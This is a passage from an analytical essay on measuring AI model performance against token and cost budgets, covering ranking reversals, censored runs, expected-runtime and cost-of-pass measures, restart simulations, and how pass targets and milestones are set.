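| High | 60.2% | 5,518 | 55.9% | 4,342 |

Gemini gained 23.6 points between low and high, nearly all of them in the second step. GPT-5.4's scores varied by no more than 3.7 points, although it wrote more than twice as much at high as at low. GPT-5.4 led at every setting, but its lead shrank from 25.5 points at low to 4.3 at high.

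Gemini's standing among other models depends on the setting. At high it scored well above DeepSeek V3.2, which reached 42.2% at its own highest setting, but at low it would have been ten points behind. Models at the same setting do not necessarily use the same number of tokens. GPT-5.4 at low wrote little more than half as many tokens as Gemini at high and still scored higher.

Tests of newer models in the autumn of 2026 had similarly mixed results. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on work with company data, raising effort from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points for the GPT-6 and Claude models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored less than two points lower at high effort than at medium, which is within the margin of error. Qwen may also have been limited by its context window, because it accounted for all 65 runs that filled the model's window.

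Some of these comparisons had little chance of detecting an effect. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the high setting made GPT-5.6 Terra use only 12% more tokens, and its score changed by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 analysed particle-physics data three times at each of four settings. All three sessions at low effort scored at most 11% of what an expert's analysis achieved. The averages at medium, high and maximum effort were 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three sessions at the default setting alone ranged from 8% to 89%. Three sessions per setting are too few to tell whether scores differ between the upper three settings, though a session cost $69 on average at maximum effort and $34 at the default.

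A model can also fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Two batches of runs at the same setting would also differ on some tasks, so a net loss of three is weak evidence that the extra effort did harm. Separate runs at each setting can reveal any such loss, but a success curve read off long runs cannot, because it counts every task solved early as solved at all larger budgets.

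### When do models change places?

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest reversal in ranking among recent models. It tested five models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, with spending limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task, and scored each answer by the share of grading criteria it met. At $1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led with 47.2%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8%. At $50, Fable led with 55.2%, and Muse Spark scored 51.9%.

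Prices explain much of this reversal. Fable's tokens are expensive, so the $1 limit bought few of them, and Fable scored zero on 38.8% of its tasks. The order might not have reversed if the limits had been equal in tokens. But customers pay in dollars, so the order at $1 still matters to them. Fable's lead at $50 is also less attractive because it spent an average of $32.36 per run, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark.

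The highest limit, $50, constrained few runs, between 0% and 16.9% depending on the model. In a separate test, three models scored slightly higher with a limit of 5 million tokens than with no limit. Benchek and colleagues suggest that a visible limit pushes a model to settle on an answer.

Every model attempted every task at every limit, so the study could compare scores on the same task across limits. Within a single limit, wherever spending and score were significantly related, models scored lower on the tasks where they spent more. Models use more tokens on hard tasks and still fail them more often. An evaluator who tested at only one limit could therefore have wrongly concluded that higher spending lowers scores.

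Comparing the spending of different models can mislead in the same way. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on a set of defensive security tasks while using about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek runs. But Opus's own score rose by 18.8 points when it could spend more than $0.80 per task.

In two other evaluations, a larger budget changed the gap between models but not their order. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested whether general-purpose agents can control robots. Within 100 turns, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 61% of 200 episodes and Opus 5 in 50%. Over the full runs, they reached 75.0% and 72.5%, which narrowed the gap to five episodes. In *CaveBench* (2026), which asks questions about pictures of physical apparatus, the gap grew because higher effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

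When two models have close scores, a small change in either score can reverse their order. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow long sets of instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 21.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 18.9% at its default setting. At maximum effort, Opus scored 21.9%, 0.4 points ahead of GPT-5.5, at roughly three times GPT-5.5's cost.

Model rankings reverse easily when the limit on output tokens is very small. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four freely available models with limits between 64 and 4,096 output tokens per question, and the leader changed on all three benchmarks. On school mathematics, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but at 1,024 GPT-OSS was far ahead of all the others. Many answers broke off at the limit. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B left 60% of the graduate-level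 science questions unfinished. On a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS led at that limit, but Qwen led among the problems that all four models had finished. These reversals matter to someone who must cap answers at a few hundred words, but they are poor evidence about agents with budgets of millions of tokens.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that, on up to 19% of questions, models answered correctly under a lower token limit but incorrectly under a higher one, even with cut-off answers excluded. They attribute this to overthinking. But their limit only cuts off the output, and they used a setting meant to make a model give the same output every time. If the model does not know the limit, an answer it completes within 512 tokens should be identical under a limit of 4,096. Variation between supposedly identical runs is therefore a likelier cause of these losses than the larger budget.

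## How is a runtime computed when some runs fail?

In a hypothetical test, models A and B each attempt the same task in ten runs, and the evaluator stops any run that reaches 2 million tokens. A succeeds in four runs, after 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 million tokens. B succeeds in eight, after an average of 1.6 million. Every failed run uses the full 2 million.

Averaging only the successful runs makes A look faster, at 1.0 million tokens against B's 1.6 million, but leaves out the 12 million tokens A used on its six failures, three quarters of its total. The average also falls when the evaluator lowers the cap. With a cap of 1 million, only A's two shortest successes would remain, and they average 0.65 million. Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Dynamic Algorithm Selection for Numerical Black-Box Optimization*, point out that the plain average of observed runtimes is not a consistent,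 unbiased estimate of the true mean, so collecting more runs does not remove the error.

Entering each failure as a runtime of 2 million tokens gives 1.6 million for A and 1.68 million for B. A's figure is still slightly lower, because this method treats a run that failed at 2 million tokens as if it had succeeded there.

### Unfinished runs and wrong answers

A run that the cap cut off is censored, because we don't know whether it would eventually have succeeded. A higher cap would not have changed the outcome of a run that ended with a wrong answer, so that run is not censored.

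In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) separate wrong answers from unfinished responses by estimating three probabilities for every budget: that the model has finished correctly, that it has finished incorrectly, and that it is still going. For example, they asked the small model Qwen3-8B for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. One response reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and settled on 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing 43 when it hit the cap.

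Scoring only the finished responses can produce a misleading trend. Suppose 20 of 100 responses finish within 1,000 tokens, 18 of them correct, and 90 finish within 4,000 tokens, 63 of them correct. Accuracy among finished responses falls from 90% to 70% because the early ones were mostly for easy questions, even though the share of all questions answered correctly rises from 18% to 63%.

In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) count the interactions an agent needs to complete a task, and set the number to infinity if it never succeeds. Before each task, they predict an upper bound on this number that should hold in, say, 90% of cases. An error is a run that exceeds its bound, and stopping a run early can hide one. Counting every stopped run as an error would make the bounds needlessly high, while ignoring the hidden errors would make the bounds fail too often.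 They therefore continue a random selection of runs and give each observed error more weight the less likely its run was to be continued.

An evaluator could treat A's failures in a similar way. Suppose she picks two of the six stopped runs at random and lets them continue to 5 million tokens, and one succeeds. She would then estimate that three of the six would succeed, giving A an estimated success rate of 70% at 5 million tokens. An estimate based on two runs is rough, but it requires at most 6 million extra tokens, compared with up to 18 million for continuing all six. She must choose the runs at random because continuing the ones that look promising would inflate the estimate.

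### Restarting until a run succeeds

For COCO, Hansen and colleagues imagine a user who restarts the algorithm after each failure until a run succeeds. They count the runtime of all these runs together, so they don't have to guess how long a failed run would have taken to succeed.

Let p be the probability that a run succeeds, S the average cost of a successful run, U the average cost of a failed one and R the expected total. With probability p, the user pays S and is done. With probability 1 − p, she pays U and is back where she began, with an expected R still to pay. So

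R = pS + (1 − p)(U + R).

Collecting the terms in R gives pR = pS + (1 − p)U, and dividing by p gives

R = S + ((1 − p)/p) × U.

In COCO's notation, this is E(RT) = E(RT success) + ((1 − p)/p) × E(RT failure). The factor (1 − p)/p is the expected number of failures before the first success. It is 0.25 if 80% of runs succeed, 1 if 50% do, and 9 if 10% do.

To estimate R from recorded runs, COCO replaces p with the observed share of successes and S and U with the observed averages. The fractions cancel, leaving the average runtime:

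aRT = (cost of all runs, up to success or stopping) / (number of successful runs).

A spent 4 million tokens on its successes and 12 million on its failures, so its aRT is 16/4 = 4.0 million. B spent 12.8 million and 4 million, so its aRT is 16.8/8 = 2.1 million. The order of the two models reverses:

| Measure (million tokens) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of successful runs only | 1.0 | 1.6 |
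| Average with each failure entered as 2 million | 1.6 | 1.68 |
| aRT | 4.0 | 2.1 |

K. Price introduced the measure in 1997 to compare optimisers, and many researchers still call it ERT, for expected running time. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013; first presented in 1998) gives the same formula for runs with a common time limit.

A's aRT is twice the cap, although none of its runs went past the cap. It is the expected number of tokens used by a policy that gives A 2 million tokens per attempt, discards each failed attempt and starts afresh until one succeeds. The policy requires a check that recognises success, and each attempt must have the same chance of success regardless of how earlier ones went. An optimiser can restart from a new random point, but for an agent, someone has to restore the files and clear the record of the previous attempt. If the model always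 gives the same output for the same input, restarting it repeats the failure.

### Simulating the restarts

An average does not show how much the total would vary from one user to the next. COCO therefore also generates artificial runtimes from the recorded runs. Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017), in *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform*, give the procedure as a short program, which amounts to this:

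1. Set the total to zero.
2. Pick one of the recorded runs at random, each with the same probability.
3. If the run failed, add everything it spent to the total, leave it among the runs to draw from, and go back to step 2.
4. If the run succeeded, add what it had spent when it reached the target, and stop. The total is one simulated runtime.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, typically between 100 and 1,000.

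For A, one simulation might draw two failures and then the success at 1.2 million, for a total of 5.2 million tokens. Another might draw the success at 0.5 million first. Over many simulations, the average approaches the aRT of 4.0 million, but the median is only 2.8 million because a few long strings of failures raise the average. A needs more than 10 million tokens when the first five draws are failures, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. For B, the probability is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A user with a firm limit of 10 million tokens might care more about that difference than the two averages.

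Tušar and colleagues use simulated restarts to compare an algorithm that always succeeds slowly with one that sometimes succeeds quickly and sometimes fails. The simulated runtimes can be longer than any actual run, so COCO's curves keep rising past the point where the experimenters stopped the algorithms. To reduce random variation, COCO can start the simulations from each recorded run in turn instead of picking the first run at random. With this method, if every run succeeded, each recorded runtime appears equally often and the simulation adds nothing to the data.

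Simulated restarts spread the information from a few successes over a wider range, but they need at least one observed success, because otherwise the procedure would never end.

### The same measure in dollars

AI evaluators have arrived at nearly the same quantity. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, start from the economics of production and define the cost-of-pass of a model m on a problem p as

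v(m, p) = C / R,

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R the probability that it gives a correct answer. Estimated from n attempts, C is the total cost divided by n, and R is the number of successes divided by n. Their ratio is the total cost divided by the number of successes, which is aRT with dollars in place of evaluations. If A's tokens cost less than about 52% of the price of B's, A is the cheaper model per success, although it needs nearly twice as many tokens.

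When a model never succeeds on a problem, Erol and colleagues set its cost-of-pass to infinity. Before averaging over problems, they add a human expert as an alternative. Each problem's cost is then the lower of the model's cost-of-pass and the expert's fee, so the average is always finite.

The fee can make up most of the result. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the assumed expert fee is $20 per problem. With Llama-3.1-8B as the only model available, the average cost is $15.33 per problem. An attempt by this model costs about a fiftieth of a cent, so nearly all of the $15.33 must be fees. Failing all eight attempts on 23 of the 30 problems would give exactly this average. The $2.03 average for OpenAI's o3-mini is consistent with three such problems and a few cents for the rest. On this test, the measure depends mostly on how many problems a model never solved.

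The calculation also assumes that the user knows in advance when to call the expert. A user who first paid for eight failed attempts would have to add their cost to the expert's fee. That cost is negligible at a fraction of a cent per attempt, but at $30 per attempt it would be many times the fee.

The security company Irregular proposed "cost per success" for cybersecurity tests, and AISI adopted it in their joint study. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, with no human alternative included. AISI and Irregular calculate it at several budgets. It is very high at small budgets because they produce hardly any successes, then falls as the budget grows, and later rises again. AISI attributes the rise to wasted spending on runs that have already made a fatal error, gone down a fruitless path or met a problem the model cannot solve at any budget. AISI recommends looking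 for the lowest point of the curve, partly because a figure taken at a single budget could overstate what a success has to cost.

### When to stop a failing run

Model A shows the same dip. Its six failed runs all went to 2 million tokens, but nothing obliged the evaluator to let them go that far. If she had stopped every run at 1.5 million, A would still have had its four successes, and the failures would have cost 9 million tokens instead of 12 million. Its aRT would have been 13/4 = 3.25 million. Repeating the calculation for other cutoffs gives:

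| Cutoff (million tokens) | Successes | Total spent (million) | aRT (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 7.7 | 3.85 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 10.9 | 3.63 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 13.0 | 3.25 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 16.0 | 4.0 |

The model is the same in every row. Two laboratories could test it with different caps, make no mistakes and publish figures that differ by half. A published aRT therefore needs its cutoff beside it. (The table also assumes that A does not change its way of working when it has a smaller limit.)

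A small increase in the cutoff lowers the aRT only if an unfinished run's chance of succeeding in the added stretch is greater than the ratio of the stretch's length to the current aRT. If the aRT is 4 million tokens per success, that chance must be more than 2.5% for the next 100,000 tokens. The aRT is lowest at the cutoff where the chance falls to that ratio.

With only ten runs, the dip is partly due to chance. Between one success and the next, raising the cutoff adds tokens but no successes, so the lowest aRT always falls on a recorded success. If A's fourth success had come at 1.7 million tokens, the best cutoff would have moved to 1.7 million. An evaluator who picks the best cutoff and reports the aRT from the same runs will tend to understate how many tokens the model needs per success. Choosing the cutoff on one batch of runs and measuring the aRT on another avoids this.

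Hansen and colleagues regard the stopping rule as part of the algorithm. An optimiser that detects it is stuck and stops early can use the saved evaluations for another attempt, so the resulting improvement in its aRT is fair. In their experience, numerical software often stops too early by default, and evolutionary software often stops too late.

The same reasoning applies to agents that can give up. If A had abandoned each of its six failed runs after 0.3 million tokens, it would have used 5.8 million in total and had an aRT of 1.45 million, well below B's 2.1 million. Its single-attempt success rate would still be four in ten.

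A cap that the evaluator imposes is harder to interpret. Hansen and colleagues warn that simulated restarts may then misrepresent the algorithm, and that the result is probably too pessimistic near or beyond the cap if fewer than half of the runs succeeded. This applies to A, where six of the ten runs were stopped. Suppose all six would have succeeded at 2.5 million tokens. Letting them continue would have used 19 million tokens for ten successes, or 1.9 million each, less than half of the 4.0 million calculated from the capped runs. The recorded data are also consistent with none of the six ever succeeding, in which case stopping them before 2 million would have saved tokens.

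Hoos and Stützle recommend examining the whole distribution of runtimes. They study algorithms that make random choices but never return a wrong solution, and measure the probability that each algorithm has solved a given problem by each point in time. The mean runtime may be enough for a user with unlimited time, but it is almost useless for a robot that must react within a fixed time, because what matters there is the probability of success by the deadline.

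They illustrate this with an algorithm whose mean runtime and standard deviation are both 100 seconds, and a user who wants to be 99% sure of a solution. If she knows only the mean, she must allow 10,000 seconds. If she also knows the standard deviation, 1,100 seconds is enough. If she also knows that the runtimes are exponentially distributed, she needs only 460 seconds.

The shape of the runtime distribution also determines whether restarts help. With an exponential distribution, a run that has gone on for an hour is no closer to success than one that has just begun, so every cutoff gives the same expected total runtime. If the chance of success per step falls as a run goes on, restarting saves time. This is probably the case for an agent that has adopted a wrong theory about a bug. If the chance rises, restarting loses progress, as it probably would for an agent halfway through a long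 but straightforward program conversion.

In one of Hoos and Stützle's examples, an algorithm solved the problem in only about 9% of its runs, however long they lasted, while a second algorithm's success rate kept rising with run length. The two success rates crossed at about 120 steps, so the experiment's cutoff determined which algorithm looked better. But with a restart about every 57 steps, the first algorithm was about 24% faster than the second.

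A short cutoff can also reduce the cost per success by abandoning difficult tasks. In *Efficient Agents*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) limited an agent based on GPT-4.1 to 12, 8 or 4 steps on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools such as a web browser. The reported cost per success, or cost-of-pass, fell from $0.98 to $0.70 to $0.48. (The costs and accuracies in the same table imply $1.32 and $1.04 for the two longer limits, but the order is the same.) Accuracy was almost the same at 12 steps (53.3%) and 8 steps (52.7%), but dropped to 41.8% at 4 steps. On the hardest questions it halved, from 30.8% to 15.4%.

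### Runs on different tasks

COCO draws its simulated restarts from runs on 15 instances of a function. This makes sense only if the instances are about equally hard for the algorithm, and Hansen and colleagues explicitly assume that every instance of a function has the same distribution of runtimes. If one instance is much harder than the rest, it dominates the average.

Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *BBOB Instance Analysis*, tested this with 500 instances of each of the 24 functions in five dimensions. They ran eight algorithms 50 times on every instance, for a total of 4.8 million runs, and compared the results after 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations. On five functions, seven of the eight algorithms performed alike on all instances. On some others, including the bent cigar, the differences between instances were statistically significant even for algorithms that should be unaffected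 by shifting or rotating a function. One possible reason is that these algorithms did not search beyond the edge of the search region, so moving the lowest point closer to the edge changed the problem. With so many runs, a test can also detect differences too small to matter. Long and colleagues still conclude that the instances preserve the general character of each function, which makes COCO's assumption a reasonable approximation.

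This assumption can't be expected to hold for two tasks in an AI suite. Suppose a model always solves one task at 1 million tokens and never solves the other within the cap of 2 million. Five runs of each use 5 million and 10 million tokens respectively, and produce five successes in total. Pooling the runs gives an aRT of 15/5 = 3 million tokens.

The pooled figure describes neither task. The aRT is 1 million tokens for the task that the model solves and undefined for the other, on which it spent 10 million tokens without success. In a simulated restart from the pooled runs, the model could fail at the difficult task and then "succeed" by drawing the easy one, but a real user cannot exchange her task for an easier one. The pooled figure also depends on how often the evaluator ran each task. With ten runs of the difficult task instead of five, it would rise to 25/5 = 5 million tokens.

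*Efficient Agents* pools in this way. It defines cost-of-pass for a single problem, following Erol and colleagues, but its overall figures divide the average cost of a run by the accuracy over the whole benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $2.19 divided by 61.82% gives the reported $3.54. The cost-of-pass for GAIA's three difficulty levels is $1.69, $3.81 and $9.04, but each level still mixes questions the agent solved with questions it did not. If a company attempts every job once and hands the failures to someone else, $3.54 is its spending per job solved, but not the expected cost of getting a particular job done by trying again.

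Pooling also affects the choice of cutoff. Hoos and Stützle ran a search algorithm on 100 logic problems that varied widely in difficulty. On single problems of this type, the runtimes were close to exponential, so no cutoff was better than any other. But on the curve averaged over all 100 problems, the best cutoff appeared to be about 750 steps. Stopping there would have improved the average only by solving easy problems more often and hard ones less often.

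Two invented tasks show how strong the effect can be. Their runtimes are exponentially distributed, with means of 1 million and 100 million tokens, and a model attempts each task equally often. For each task alone, the number of tokens used per success is the same at every cutoff. When the tasks are pooled, it is about 2.0 million at a cutoff of 0.1 million tokens, 5.6 million at 5 million, and 29 million at 50 million. The pooled figure rises even though no run has made a fatal error or got stuck. As the cutoff grows, more runs on the easy task finish before reaching it, so a larger share of the tokens goes to the hard task.

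AISI and Irregular calculated cost per success over sets of difficult challenges, so some of the rise at large budgets may come from combining challenges rather than from runs that had gone wrong. Separate curves for each challenge would be needed to tell how much. An evaluator who chose the budget with the lowest cost per success for the whole set could stop runs on the hardest challenges while they still had a fair chance of success, and so could miss dangerous abilities.

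Restarts therefore have to be simulated from repeated runs of the same task. COCO does not average runtimes over different functions, although Hansen and colleagues allow that one could after taking logarithms, which stops the largest values from dominating the average. Vermetten, Wang and colleagues avoid the same problem by ranking algorithms on each function before combining the results.

### How many runs does a task need?

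An aRT is unstable when few runs succeed. If one run in ten succeeds, at 1 million tokens, and the other nine fail after using the full 2 million, the aRT is 19 million. If one of those nine had also succeeded at 1 million, the aRT would be 9 million.

Hansen and colleagues note that 4 successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly from 0 in 15 at the usual 5% level. The gap looks even larger in this case because only one system has a runtime. If two systems were equally good and four of their 30 runs succeeded, all four successes would belong to the same system about 10% of the time. With five successes, the probability is about 4%.

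Most AI evaluations use far fewer than 15 runs per task. McFadyen and colleagues made five under each condition. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will fail all five runs about one time in six, leaving the task without a runtime. Erol and colleagues made eight attempts per problem. A model with a 10% chance of success has a 43% chance of failing all eight. Its estimated cost-of-pass is then infinite, although the true value is ten times the cost of an attempt.

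Leaving out the systems that never succeeded would also bias the comparison. Vermetten, Wang and colleagues used data from 182 algorithms, but included an algorithm on a function only if it had made at least 15 runs and reached the final target at least once. Between 4 and 155 algorithms qualified, depending on the function and the number of dimensions. On the hardest problems, any average over the qualifying algorithms therefore covers only a small, unusually successful group.

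An evaluator who has a budget of 300 runs must decide how to divide them among tasks. Fifteen runs on each of 20 tasks would give usable runtimes, but only for a small sample of tasks. Three runs on each of 100 tasks would give a better estimate of the share of tasks that the model can solve, but each runtime would be based on at most three successes.

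## What is the target when a task is simply passed or failed?

A run has a runtime only if someone has defined the target it must reach. On a BBOB function, the target is a number that COCO's designers can set at any value. An agent's task usually has a single pass mark, chosen by whoever wrote the test.

### COCO's ladder of targets

Each COCO target for a problem instance is the function's lowest value on that instance (the reference value) plus a distance called the precision. If the lowest value is 80 on one instance and −20 on another, a precision of 0.1 gives targets of 80.1 and −19.9. The two targets should be about equally hard to reach.

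COCO's 51 target precisions shrink by a factor of about 1.58 at each step, so five steps make a factor of ten. Suppose an algorithm starts with an error of 100 and cuts it tenfold every 100 evaluations. It reaches a new target every 20 evaluations and the last one after 1,000. If the experimenter stops it after 500 evaluations, its error is 0.001, and we know the runtime for 26 targets. For each of the other 25, we know only that the runtime is more than 500 evaluations.

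Hansen and colleagues treat each combination of an instance and a target as a separate problem. With 24 functions, 15 instances of each and 51 targets, 360 runs for a given dimension produce up to 18,360 runtimes. Runtimes from the same run are not independent, because a run that gets stuck early misses all the harder targets. Using many targets therefore describes each run in detail but doesn't replace repeated runs.

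Hansen and colleagues have the designer of the benchmark suite choose the target precisions, so that readers do not have to interpret raw function values.

### Targets taken from a reference algorithm

The same precision can be trivial on one function and out of reach on another. To correct for this, COCO's designers derive "runlength-based targets" from reference budgets. Suppose a function has ten variables and one of the chosen budgets is ten evaluations per variable, or 100 in all. In stored data, a reference algorithm needed an average of 80 evaluations to reach a precision of 1, 96 to reach 0.63 and 115 to reach 0.40. The target for this budget is 0.40, the easiest precision for which the reference algorithm needed more than 100 evaluations. On a function with many local valleys, the same budget might give a target of 25. The two targets differ by a factor of about 60, but the reference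 algorithm needed slightly more than 100 evaluations to reach each one.

COCO's usual reference is a composite. For each function, dimension and precision, it uses the data of the 2009 workshop entrant with the lowest average runtime. On the graph that combines all functions, the composite is two to three times faster than the best single entrant at any point. An algorithm can therefore fall well short of the reference and still beat every individual 2009 entrant.

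*Revisiting Bayesian Optimization in the light of the COCO benchmark* (2021) applies this method with eight targets per function, set at the values the composite had reached after 0.5 to 20 evaluations per variable. Each optimiser gets 30 evaluations per variable, so it can use up to 60 times as many evaluations as the composite to reach the easiest target, but only 1.5 times as many to reach the hardest. An optimiser that always needs twice as many evaluations as the composite will therefore miss the hardest target.

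Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that these targets depend on the reference data. If random search were the reference, a budget of 100 evaluations would give a much easier target on most functions, so results from two studies are comparable only if their targets come from the same data.

### One pass mark per task

A run on a pass/fail task gives one runtime if it passes and none if it fails, so a repair that passes 19 of 20 tests counts the same as an empty file. In the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues, five runs on each of TerminalBench's 86 tasks could give at most 430 runtimes per model under each test condition.

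The evaluator also can't set an easier target for a weak model or a harder one for a strong model. A suite can compensate only by including tasks of different difficulty, but a model may solve a hard programming task and fail an easy one. On the sphere function, by contrast, an algorithm that reaches a harder precision target has already reached the easier ones, because they are stages of the same search.

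### Milestones

Evaluators can create intermediate targets by splitting a long task into steps. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes finding a way in, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. The evaluators record how many tokens the agent had used by the time it completed each step, so one run can give up to 32 runtimes.

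In AISI's first comparison on this scenario, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, so all seven models would have scored zero on a pass/fail basis, despite clear progress from the oldest to the newest. Full completion has since become a useful target too. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

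COCO's precisions are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but an attack's steps may not be evenly spaced in difficulty. The best run completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps. AISI estimates that those 22 would take an expert about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole attack, so the run was 69% complete by number of steps but only 43% by expert time. If expert time is a fair guide to difficulty for a model, the average number of steps completed overstates how far the models got.

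Milestones also depend on the route the evaluators expect. An agent that found an unplanned way to the database could reach the goal without completing some milestones, and the evaluators would have to decide whether to credit the ones it skipped.

### A threshold on a graded answer

When graders award points, a threshold score can serve as the target. On HealthBench, each of the physicians' criteria carries positive or negative points, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. For analyses that needed a pass or fail, McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median of the best scores from all runs.

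With a threshold, rescaling partial credit can no longer reverse the order of two averages, but 0.38 has no medical meaning. It is the level that about half of these runs reached, so adding stronger models would raise it. For clinical use, an evaluator would want to know what score makes an answer safe to give to a patient. Using several thresholds, such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, would give several runtimes per run and make the choice of any one threshold matter less.

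Noisy grading can also make a run pass when it should fail. McFadyen and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the grader and checked a sample of its scores against two stronger models. Where the stronger two agreed, GPT-4o-mini's scores were right on average, but their errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions. They do in an average, but a run succeeds if its best submission crosses the threshold, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose every answer in a run should score 0.20. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, one answer has a 23% chance of scoring 0.38 or more, and at least one of three has a 54% chance. The real effect is probably smaller, because the study found that errors cluster on the same questions.

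### Tasks with a continuous score

The ladder applies most directly to tasks where an agent improves something measurable, such as the speed of a program. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 agents to speed up scientific programs that already worked. Each agent had eight hours for each of the 32 tasks. The eight hours are the budget, and the finished program's running time is the quality of the result.

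The benchmark reports the share of tasks on which the new program is correct and at least 1.25, 2, 5 or 10 times as fast as the original. Each speedup is a target, so if the original takes 60 seconds, the first two targets are 48 and 30 seconds. The table shows how many of the 32 tasks met those two targets for four of the agents.

| Model | At least 1.25 times as fast | At least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
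| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 24 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15 | 12 |
| Hy3 | 12 | 9 |

GPT-6.1 Terra is far ahead of GLM-5.2 at the lower target and behind it at the higher one. Each agent had only one run per task, so the gap of four tasks at the higher target could be luck, but the overall patterns clearly differ. Terra found a modest improvement on most programs, while GLM-5.2 usually either found a large one or fell short of the lower target. A pass/fail test of correctness would have put Terra at the top, because all 32 of its programs were correct.

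The lowest target must be too high to reach by chance. When Liu and colleagues timed the unchanged programs again, they measured between 0.923 and 1.017 times the original speed, so a program that reaches 1.25 has almost certainly improved. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests agents on physics simulations for graphics processors, sets its highest target at 1.05 times the speed of a reference program, because anything just above 1 is within timing noise. Its lower targets, 0.5 and 0.9, give credit to correct programs that are slower than the reference. Failed submissions stay in the denominator, as missing runtimes do in COCO's distributions.

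These figures are still fixed-budget results, because *Accelerate Bench* reports how many tasks reached each target within eight hours, but not when they reached it. The runs contain much of the information needed to find those times, because agents repeatedly send versions of their program to a public test that measures its speed. An evaluator could save every version and later run it on the hidden inputs used for the final score. The time at which the agent submitted the first version to reach twice the original speed on those inputs would be a runtime in COCO's sense.

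### What should the reference be?

BBOB's targets descend towards a known optimum. For most programs, nobody knows the fastest possible version, so *Accelerate Bench* measures speed-up relative to the original program. A twofold speed-up may therefore be easy to reach if the original is badly written and impossible if it is already well tuned.

A human-written solution gives a second fixed point. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, set 36 tasks in fields such as program speed, graphics code and model training, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Each task has a deliberately poor starting version and a better reference solution that the agent never sees. For speed tasks, the score is

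s = ½ × log(start / result) / log(start / reference),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where the three quantities are running times. If the starting version takes 100 seconds and the reference 10, a result of 32 seconds scores about 0.25, 10 seconds scores 0.5, and 1 second scores 1. Equal steps in the score are equal ratios of running time, as on COCO's ladder. A target of 0.5 means "as good as the human solution" on every speed task, whether that takes a tenfold improvement or a hundredfold one.

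On other tasks, including some in model training, *AutoLab* uses a linear score that already reaches 1 at the human solution, so the score cannot show how far an agent surpasses that solution. An evaluator who keeps the raw results can add harder targets later.

Where the best possible score is known, COCO's spacing of targets can be used. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes how AIRS-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, is scored using the logarithm of the distance to the optimum. On a task where 100% accuracy is possible, going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. The worst score of any agent tested is set to 0 and the best published result to 1. Adding one very weak agent would therefore raise the other agents' scores. Using a fixed starting solution as the zero point avoids this.

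None of these benchmarks sets runlength-based targets, though they could. An evaluator could have engineers spend eight hours speeding up a program, record the program's speed after one, two, four and eight hours, and use those four speeds as targets. The evaluator could then report that an agent reached in 40 minutes the speed that took the engineers four hours. A single reference solution isn't enough for this comparison, because it shows the human's final speed but not how long each stage took.

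People are expensive and vary a lot, so four or five engineers would give only a rough average. A model costs less to use as a reference, and an evaluator can run it often enough to estimate an average runtime for every target. The model may later be withdrawn, but its recorded results remain usable, just as COCO's data from 2009 are still usable. Targets that are running times are less durable. Xu and colleagues had to calibrate their starting and reference values for the machines they used, and new machines would require new measurements.

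A pure pass/fail task has one target, passing, and a reference result adds no others. It can only show how long someone else took to pass, which measures the task's difficulty.

### Does the agent know that it has succeeded?

An optimiser receives the function's value at every point it tries. Its distance from the optimum is unknown, but it can always identify the best point it has tried and returns that one. By contrast, an agent may produce the right answer to a question without recognising it as correct.

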